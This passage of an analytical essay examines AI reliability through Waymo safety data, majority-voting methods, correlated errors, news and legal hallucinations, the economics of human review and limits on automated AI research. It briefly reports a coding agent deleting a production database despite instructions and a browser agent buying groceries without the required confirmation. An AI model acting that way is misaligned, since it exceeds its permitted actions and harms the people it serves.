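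eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the service's growth as 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and Fortune reported more than half a million in November 2026. In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Counting crashes regardless of fault, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes (82% fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

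Those two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles. That is six nines of reliability per mile but five per ten-mile trip. Because the number of nines depends on the unit, comparing a car's nines with a chatbot's makes little sense, but changes over time are easier to compare.

The next table shows how Waymo's crash rates have compared with those of human drivers over time. The early figures are Waymo's data as reported by techyes (2023), Highways News (*Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*) and eWeek. The later figures come from Waymo's update at 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) and the September analysis.

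| Driverless miles so far | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million (2023) | 85% | not given |
| 22 million (2024) | 73% | not given |
| 56 million (2025) | not given | 85% |
| 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| 220 million (to March 2026) | 82% | 94% |
| 270 million (to June 2026) | 82% | 95% |

In 2023, Waymo's injury crash rate was 85% lower than that of human drivers, and the gap has not grown since. A further nine, meaning a tenfold cut in the remaining crashes, would have raised the reduction to 98.5%. The lack of progress doesn't prove that the next nine is hard to achieve, because the totals are cumulative, which can mask recent improvement, and Waymo has moved into new cities. The totals also include crashes that other drivers cause, many of which Waymo's software may be unable to prevent.

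Serious crashes fell from 15% of the human rate to 5%, which is about half a nine, but they are so rare that luck could explain part of the fall. At 170 million miles, Waymo estimated that it was preventing about one serious crash every eight days while driving more than 4 million miles a week. These figures imply that its cars had had about three serious crashes by then, and still only about three by 270 million miles. If the rate had not improved, there would have been about a 15% chance of no serious crashes in the next 100 million miles.

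An independent study supports the comparison with human drivers but does not establish a rate of improvement. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco.

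These records also reflect human help. Kelly points out that remote staff still assist Waymo's cars, and he thinks the cars would probably be less safe than human drivers without them. Karpathy suspects that people are more involved than passengers realise, though he says he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. Kelly estimates that Waymo has spent about $25 billion so far and will need at least another decade and another $25 billion before one person can look after 100,000 cars. That fits the equal-cost claim only if Waymo still has as many nines to add as it has already achieved.

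### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's troubles on freeways show how a system that performs very well on average can keep failing in one situation. In June 2026 the company recalled more than 3,800 cars because they might enter closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The next day a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic.

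On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, its second freeway halt of the year. Waymo also issued two recalls covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. One of the recalls still had no fix on November 30. Waymo is addressing the freeway problem for now by keeping the cars off freeways. It said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

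The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so eleven incidents in 40 days is at most about one per 2 million miles. The rate per freeway mile must have been higher. The 82% figure may be a poor measure of this risk, because one edition of Waymo's safety data page compares the cars with human drivers on surface streets. Because the whole fleet runs closely related software, a fault found in a handful of cars took every car off the freeway.

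### Proving a nine by testing

Even if every nine takes the same work to build, proving it by testing takes ten times as many attempts as the nine before. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in N attempts, a tester needs about 3N attempts in a row without a failure, which is about 300 for 99% reliability, 3,000 for 99.9% and 300,000 for 99.999%. Both claims may therefore be right, one about engineering and the other about testing.

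The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical tests cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. Showing that software meets the aviation standard of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would, by the same rule, require 3 billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Human drivers cause a death about once per 100 million miles, by Kelly's figures. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do better, Waymo would need to drive about 300 million miles without causing one, which is slightly more than its September total.

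### How far cars are a model for software

Karpathy thinks the comparison with cars holds for production software, because a mistake there can expose millions of people's personal data, but not for casual projects in which failures are harmless. Patel adds that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, and that a coding agent with the same error rate would make its first mistake much sooner because it works much faster. Software engineering also covers far more kinds of task than driving.

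But software has large advantages. Karpathy grants that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world." A company can copy an agent without building another car, and where a program can score the results, it can run 300,000 tests in parallel. Unlike a car, an agent can also undo a mistake by throwing away a bad draft. Patel suggests that self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Karpathy is unsure how much of this developers really get without further work.

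If METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, the failure rate on a fixed short task falls tenfold in about 12 months under a constant hazard, or about 20 months under the Weibull curve. At the older doubling time of seven months, the same drop takes about two or three years. Agents may therefore be gaining nines somewhat faster than Karpathy's team did at Tesla, although these rough estimates extend METR's curves well beyond the success rates it measures. They also don't measure the cost of a nine, because AI companies' spending rose steeply over the same years.

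### Voting as a cheaper route

A developer can also gain nines without improving the model, by running it several times and taking the majority answer. If three independent attempts are each right 90% of the time, all three are right in 72.9% of cases and exactly two are right in 24.3%. The majority is therefore right in 97.2% of cases, and more attempts raise that figure further.

| Attempts | Chance that the majority is right |
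|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% |
| 9 | 99.91% |
| 13 | 99.99% |

Each additional nine requires four more attempts, so voting follows Karpathy's rule almost exactly. Voting improves reliability only if the right answer is more common than the wrong one. If each attempt is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

Voting is most useful when it corrects each small step before an error can spread. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that got 99.9% of moves right would have practically no chance of finishing without an error.

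Their system works as follows:

1. It gives each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, along with the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model answers with one move and the resulting position.
3. The system discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, since these are often signs of confused reasoning.
4. It keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other, and then passes the new position to the next copy.

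The system completed every move correctly. Most moves needed only three or so votes, but one took 18 rounds.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the system waits for a lead of k votes, then

chance that the right answer wins = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For a task with s steps, the total cost is approximately

cost = c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1))

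where c is the cost of one answer and v is the share of answers that the system does not discard. The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of s, so the cost grows as s ln s. At 99.9% accuracy per vote, a billion-step task would need a lead of four votes, compared with three for a million steps.

According to the formula, a model with 90% accuracy needs a voting lead of eight and about ten calls per move for a 95% chance of completing the million moves. A model with 99.9% accuracy needs about three calls per move. Two more nines of accuracy therefore cut the number of calls by only about 70%, so the less accurate model can cost less overall if its calls are cheap enough.

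These savings depend on splitting the task into very small steps. If each copy had to make 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy, two copies would almost never produce the same correct sequence, and the cost would be more than 10,000 times higher.

### When several attempts make the same mistake

All these calculations assume that errors are independent. Engineers have long used voting in hardware, where parts wear out at different times, but design mistakes may not be independent. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

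Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and required each program to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. They then ran the programs on a million more tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

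About half of the faults affected more than one program. Several students, for instance, forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

Voting would still have helped. In Knight and Leveson's published counts, a single program failed on average about 700 times per million tests. From the same counts, one can calculate that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would have failed on the same test about 37 times per million. If failures had been independent, that figure would have been about one. Voting therefore gained a little more than one nine, instead of the almost three predicted by the theory. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may deliver less than the theory predicts, not that it never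 works. They advised against relying on it where a failure could endanger lives until more evidence was available, and noted that their result might not extend to other programs.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have revived interest in the method by making extra versions cheap. But copies of one model are likely to share more mistakes than 27 students do, and models from different laboratories may share many too. In Princeton's repeated runs, most failures of even the strongest agents recurred on a second attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, always fails on 5% of tasks and fails at random on the rest. Taking the majority result of three runs would raise its success rate to 94.2%, but adding more runs could not raise it above 95%.

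Meyerson and colleagues met the same problem on a small scale. A few moves had far higher error rates than the others for no obvious reason. When the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than would happen by chance. Discarding those answers removed enough of the shared errors for voting to succeed. Where that is not enough, the team suggests rewording the prompt between votes or using different models.

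### Which tasks allow splitting

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, a short description contains everything the model needs for the next move, and any two correct answers match exactly. A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle, as the team acknowledges, so the experiment demonstrates reliable execution rather than the ability to find a plan.

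Converting records between formats or applying a fixed rule to thousands of forms could meet the same conditions. The method is much harder to apply to writing a report or designing an experiment, where good answers differ and each decision depends on many earlier ones. Meyerson and colleagues have also begun to let models vote on how to divide a task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether there are important problems that can't be split this way.

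Some tasks that resist splitting have a verifier instead, and then one correct attempt is enough, even if most attempts fail.

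## Errors in deployed systems and the cost of checking them

Most people who use AI run a system once and decide for themselves whether to check the result. The available records of errors come mainly from newsrooms, courts and a few widely reported accidents. They confirm that the errors found in laboratory tests also reach real users, but they rarely include an error rate. Whether a system is worth using depends on its error rate, how serious its errors are and how easily someone can catch them.

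### Answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is the largest study of how deployed chatbots handle news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers, and missing context in 14%.

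Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers. Some answers had no source, and others cited pages that did not support the claim. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant issue would be about 34%.

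The 45% figure also counts accurate answers that gave too little context, so it is not a hallucination rate. The raters work for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, and their prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material, which few ordinary users would do. Results varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

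The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's own sample with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Refusals also fell, from 3% in the first round to 0.5% across all the broadcasters in the second, so the improvement did not come from the assistants declining more questions.

No repeat of the study appears to have come out in 2026. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although the answers date from before the release of GPT-5. Two smaller tests in 2026 had more favourable results. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers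 were accurate and that no model repeated the main falsehoods the team was looking for. But some chatbots gave outdated figures as current, or gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The American broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard tested chatbots with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. This comparison is useful because people who give up chatbots will probably use search engines instead.

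### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By late November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline.

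Part of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, yet the database had only 690 two weeks before the end of 2025. He must have found many of the 2025 cases months later. He is still adding older cases. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 cases in mid-October, so Charlotin added 150 over the next six weeks. At most 117 of those are from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 are from earlier quarters.

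However, the count also rises with use, so it could obscure an improvement. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI use in court filings grew at all during 2026, a constant number of cases would mean fewer errors per AI-assisted filing.

Charlotin notes that the database covers only court decisions, not all fake citations. It would miss a false citation that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. Nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, so the count can't be turned into an error rate. This may explain why experts read similar evidence differently. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The barrister Matthew Lee, who had expected better technology to solve the problem by now, still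 considers it significant in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). People representing themselves account for 64% of his British entries and lawyers for 18%, but Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors.

To get a rate, researchers have to check a whole set of documents, whether or not anyone has complained about them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 were hallucinated. That is 0.13% of all the references audited, or about one in 755, but the rate for 2025 must be higher because the 111 million include references from earlier years. The rate for AI-written references would be higher still, since people wrote many of the references in the audit. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction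 of these errors, although it is relatively easy to check whether a paper exists.

### Three failures by AI products

Rabanser and colleagues describe three well-known failures of products that had seemed reasonably capable in internal assessments. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A few months earlier the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It placed a $31.43 order on Instacart without asking him, even though OpenAI's safeguards required the user to confirm purchases. In 2024 ten journalists asked New York City's business chatbot the same question and got different answers, all of them wrong.

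These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often, because none includes a count of the times the same product worked correctly. The failures also differ in how much harm they could do and how easy they are to notice. Fowler lost at most $31.43 and could see the charge. A business owner who followed the city's advice might not learn that they were breaking the law until an inspector arrived.

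Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by five researchers including Narayanan and Kapoor, recommends an incident-reporting system like the one in aviation. Such a system would show which kinds of failure recur, but calculating failure rates would also require AI companies to publish how many tasks their agents attempt, the equivalent of an airline's flight hours.

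### When unchecked work pays

The rule for guessing on a test that penalises wrong answers also applies to unchecked work. If a correct result is worth V and an error costs L, a system with a success rate of p pays on average only when

p > L/(V + L)

| Cost of an error, compared with the value of a success | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 10 times | 91% |
| 100 times | 99% |
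| 1,000 times | 99.9% |
| 100,000 times | 99.999% |

The number of nines a job needs therefore depends on how much harm an error does relative to the value of a success. Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement of 99.9% to 99.999% reliability for autonomous work with serious consequences makes sense if an error does about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much harm as a success does good. That ratio is plausible for an agent that can delete a company's records, but far too high for one that sorts holiday photos.

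A company can also break even by reducing the damage each error does. If it can restore a deleted database from an hourly backup, it loses an hour's work instead of all its data. Suppose the backup cuts the loss per error from 1,000 times the value of a success to 20 times. The success rate needed to break even then falls from 99.9% to about 95%. The Princeton researchers consider ways to undo an agent's actions especially important when no person is there to catch mistakes.

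The rule uses averages, so it is a poor guide when one error could bankrupt a company. It also assumes that whoever decides to skip the check suffers the consequences of the error. When a lawyer files an invented citation, part of the harm falls on the client and the court. By Vaquill's count, 116 of 587 US entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction, and the median payment, among entries with a payment, was $3,000.

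### When checking makes a 90% system useful

Suppose that a person reviews every result, at a cost of C each, and catches and discards every bad one. Each use is then worth pV − C, so the system is worth using when p is greater than C/V. The table shows a task on which a success is worth $100, an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $20.

| Success rate | Average value without review | Average value with review |
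|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$450 | $30 |
| 90% | −$10 | $70 |
| 98% | $78 | $78 |
| 99.9% | $98.90 | $79.90 |

Review lowers the break-even success rate from 91% to 20%. Review is the better option until the success rate, p, reaches 98%. At that point the expected cost of errors, (1 − p)L, where L is the cost of one error, equals the cost of the review.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss one error in five, the 90% system is still worth $50 per use. But if each error costs $100,000, the company loses an average of $1,930 per use with the same reviewers. For the company to break even, they would have to catch 99.3% of the errors. Human review can therefore make up for an unreliable system at high stakes only if reviewers catch nearly every error.

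The comparison so far has been with not doing the task at all, but someone who would otherwise do it by hand cares about the time saved. Suppose the task takes 60 minutes by hand, checking takes 12 minutes, and the person redoes every failed result from scratch. With a 90% reliable system, the average is 18 minutes (12 for checking and 6 for redoing failures), which is 3.3 times as fast as working by hand. With a 99% reliable system, it is 12.6 minutes. Going from 99% to 99.9% would save only about half a minute more, whereas dropping the check would save 12 minutes. In work like this, very high reliability is valuable mainly because it lets people stop checking.

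How much work checking takes depends on the kind of error. Hicks points out that AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. Software can look up a case in court records, but finding a harmful argument takes someone who understands the dispute. If better models stop inventing cases, the remaining errors may be rarer but harder to find.

Checking only the results that a system marks as doubtful could save people time, but most agents in the Princeton experiment didn't distinguish their successes from their failures well enough for this to work well. Many users hardly check at all. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The EBU and BBC's report cites a survey in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to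 summarise information accurately.

### Oversight in stages in Utah

Utah is testing a gradual move from full review to occasional checks. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the safeguards. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

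At first, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. Later review can only correct mistakes already made, and the weekly sample mainly measures how often they occur.

The sample sizes limit how much reliability the early stages can establish. If physicians found no errors among the first 100 patients, they could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 3%. By the break-even rule, a 3% error rate is acceptable without advance approval if the harm from an error is less than about 32 times the benefit of a correct prescription. After 500 patients without an error, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 0.6%, and the harm could be up to about 166 times the benefit. That much evidence seems reasonable for a cream whose usual side effect is irritated skin, but it would be far too little for a drug that could kill a patient if prescribed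 wrongly.

An earlier Utah pilot with higher stakes allows a system from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including drugs for diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) instead describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, which would provide much more evidence about each kind of risk.

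Deseret News (2026) reports that Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often the system endangers patients, because a mismatch may be harmless or the physician may be wrong. If every mismatch were a system error, renewing prescriptions without a physician's check would be worthwhile only if the harm from an error were less than 99 times the benefit of a correct renewal. When an Axios reporter tried to renew a normally eligible prescription, the system refused and transferred the reporter to a video call with a doctor. Such a refusal takes up a doctor's time but avoids a possibly dangerous error.

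The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with its partners for the acne pilot, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and explicitly does not endorse the technology. Physically harmed patients can still seek remedies under laws that the agreement doesn't waive, so the company has a financial reason to prevent errors even after physicians stop approving each prescription.

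### Assisting a person and replacing one

The Princeton researchers distinguish augmentation, in which a person approves the AI's output before it takes effect, from automation, in which the output is the final action. They write that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system if its failures are unpredictable. Coding assistants are their main example of successful augmentation. Programmers adopted these tools widely despite their errors because they can review the code before using it. They can also run tests and return to an earlier version, which keeps both C and L low.

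No one reviews a customer service chatbot's answers before customers see them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. The company therefore bears the cost of wrong answers its staff never saw.

But having a person in charge doesn't guarantee that anyone checks. The lawyers in Charlotin's database were responsible for their filings and the AI was nominally only assisting them, yet many evidently relied on citations they had not looked up. A reviewer who comes to trust a system can stop checking its work, which turns assistance into automation without anyone deciding to, and the temptation grows as errors become rarer. The Princeton researchers acknowledge that human work with agents on long tasks remains "woefully under-theorized and under-measured".

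Assistance can also reduce the need for human labour without fully automating anyone's job. In the example of the 60-minute task, a 90% system lets one person do the work of about three. If demand stays the same, an employer needs far fewer people, even though someone still checks every result. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that unreliability helps explain AI's limited effect on employment. Their explanation therefore fits best where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, or where errors are too serious to risk missing.

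On this evidence, unreliability limits unattended use much more than it limits use in general. The amount of automation it prevents is harder to estimate, because records of deployed systems leave out the tasks that organisations never automated. Organisations may also hold back for reasons unrelated to errors. For example, Utah had to grant Nolla relief from its licensing rules before the company's system could write prescriptions, however accurate the system was.

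## How errors would limit automated AI research, in theory

The main reason to think that AI systems could speed up AI research before they become reliable is that a research laboratory can throw failed work away, while a company that acts on a wrong answer usually has to live with the result. This advantage is smaller if errors stay hidden, if repeating the work takes months, or if a person has to check every result. Some simple models from statistics and economics show roughly how much these problems could limit the speedup.

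### Keeping the best of many attempts

Suppose an AI system proposes changes to the way a laboratory trains its models, and only 2% of them are improvements. The system is too unreliable to work unsupervised, but if its proposals are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 is good (pass@100) is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. With a perfect verifier, the laboratory can keep any improvements and lose only the computing time spent on the other proposals.

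Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that most AI progress comes from trial and error. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI agents are well placed to do this because they can test changes quickly and see which ones speed up their own progress.

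The argument is weaker when the verifier makes mistakes. Say that a test passes 95% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 20 are good and 19 of those pass, but so do 49 of the 980 bad ones. Only 28% of the accepted ideas are good. If p is the share of all ideas that are good, a the share of good ideas that pass and b the share of bad ideas that pass, then

share of accepted ideas that are good = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

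| Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | Accepted per 1,000 ideas | Share of accepted ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 19 good, 49 bad | 28% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 20 good, 49 bad | 29% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19 good, 5 bad | 80% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 10 good, 5 bad | 67% |

A test that passes a tenth as many bad ideas raises the share of accepted ideas that are good from 28% to 80%, while one that passes nearly every good idea hardly changes it. A test that rejects half the good ideas can still be useful, because the laboratory can generate twice as many. But generating more ideas doesn't make up for a test that passes too many bad ones, because the numbers of good and bad ideas accepted rise in proportion.

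Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in programming. They had models write short programs, selected those that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on them. Of the selected programs, those by weaker models were more likely to fail the hidden tests. As a result, some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

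Extra attempts could even do harm. Models solve the easy tasks within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even if computing was free. Current models would give different figures, but the limit applies to any model whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong work. Proof checkers such as Lean are the main exception.

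### Cheap tests first

Laboratories test ideas in stages. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of a detailed scenario of fast AI progress called AI 2027, describes researchers trying ideas in tiny training runs, then in small ones, and scaling up only the most promising. Suppose the first test uses one unit of computing per idea and the second uses ten, and both have the error rates in the first row of the table. Testing 1,000 ideas and then retesting the 68 that pass uses 1,680 units. About 18 good ideas and two bad ones remain, so 88% are good. Many false alarms in the first test are therefore not a big problem if there is enough computing for the second.

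That result holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. Suppose ten of the bad ideas improve small models but do nothing for large ones. They will pass tests on small models as often as the 20 good ideas do, so however many of these tests are run, good ideas will make up at most two thirds of the ideas that pass.

Small-scale tests can also reject the best ideas. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. Generating more ideas makes up for a test that rejects good ideas at random, but not for one that always rejects the same kind.

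How well small experiments predict large ones may therefore matter more than how often an AI system is wrong. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

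### Which stages of research are easy to check

Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a program either passes its tests or doesn't, but it is hard to judge how much a piece of research contributes to its field. Anthropic also sees people's remaining advantage in choosing problems and knowing which results to trust. These remarks suggest roughly the following order of errors, from quickest to slowest to catch. The times are rough guesses.

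| Stage | How an error usually comes to light | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program crashes or fails a test | Minutes or hours |
| Small experiments | A repeat gives a different result | Hours or days |
| Ideas for a single change | The change fails in small experiments | Days or weeks |
| Interpretation of results | Later experiments contradict the conclusion | Weeks or months |
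| Large training runs | The finished model is worse than expected | Months |
| Ideas about what to study | A rival succeeds with a neglected approach | Years, if ever |
| Safety checks | A model passes and then does harm | Possibly only after the harm |

Good judgement about what to study is valuable and hard to test. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company would progress if everyone were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, and better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. In the first row of the earlier table, increasing the share of good ideas by that factor, from 2% to 6.5%, would raise the share of accepted ideas that are good from 28% to 57%. The respondents were friends of the two forecasters, so the survey is little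 more than informed opinion.

Safety checks are a special case, because a missed danger looks like a safe result. An unreliable check slows research only if the laboratory refuses to continue without a better one. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system (one with goals its developers did not intend) could corrupt the systems it helps to build, and that each later generation would make the original error harder to trace.

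### Human checking and Amdahl's law

Even where errors are easy to catch, someone may have to spend time catching them. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents, with human judgement as the part that stays slow. If a share p of the work becomes N times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

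overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose that checking takes 10% or 30% of the time in a research project and that AI speeds up everything else.

| Speed-up of everything else | Overall, if checking takes 10% | Overall, if checking takes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 3.3 times |

These limits still allow a great deal of acceleration. At ten times the present speed, a year's progress would take about five weeks, and at 3.3 times, between three and four months. Anthropic suggests that setting the direction may be a single-digit percentage of the work. If people kept only 5% of the work, the limit would be 20 times the present speed.

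Unreliable AI lowers the limit on how much research can speed up, because it gives people more to check. Suppose that checking one result takes 10% of the original project time, and that people have to check a new attempt after every failure. If every attempt succeeded, research could go at most ten times faster. If half succeed, checking takes 20% of the original time and the limit falls to five times. The limit is nine times with a 90% success rate and 9.99 times with 99.9%. Improving reliability further therefore adds very little speed unless it lets people check less. Checking only one result in ten would raise the limit to about 100 times.

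Amdahl's law also assumes that the checking is sequential and that the mix of work stays the same. A laboratory could hire more reviewers, or use AI reviewers, though these may miss the AI authors' errors. It could also do more of the research that needs little checking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law, under which extra agents can get more routine work done in the same time even when they can't finish a fixed project any sooner.

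*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for such shifts with a more general limit. If AI has automated a share α of research tasks and has unlimited computing, research capacity can be at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers could achieve alone. Here σ, which is below 1, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, no substitution is possible and the limit is the same as Amdahl's, ten times with 90% of tasks automated. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times. With 70% of tasks automated, the two limits are 3.3 and 11 times. The force of the bottleneck objection thus depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well. Extra experiments can make up for careless interpretation to some extent, but it is hard to see what could replace a missing safety check.

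### The O-ring model and large training runs

The O-ring model describes how bad steps can limit a whole process, much as Amdahl's law does for slow ones. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The newsletter The Scaffold credits the economist Michael Kremer with turning the idea into a theory in which output is the product of the quality of every part. If six stages of a project each have a 90% chance of being sound, the whole project has a 53% chance. Raising five of them to 99.9% brings the total to just under 90%, and only improving the sixth can raise it much further.

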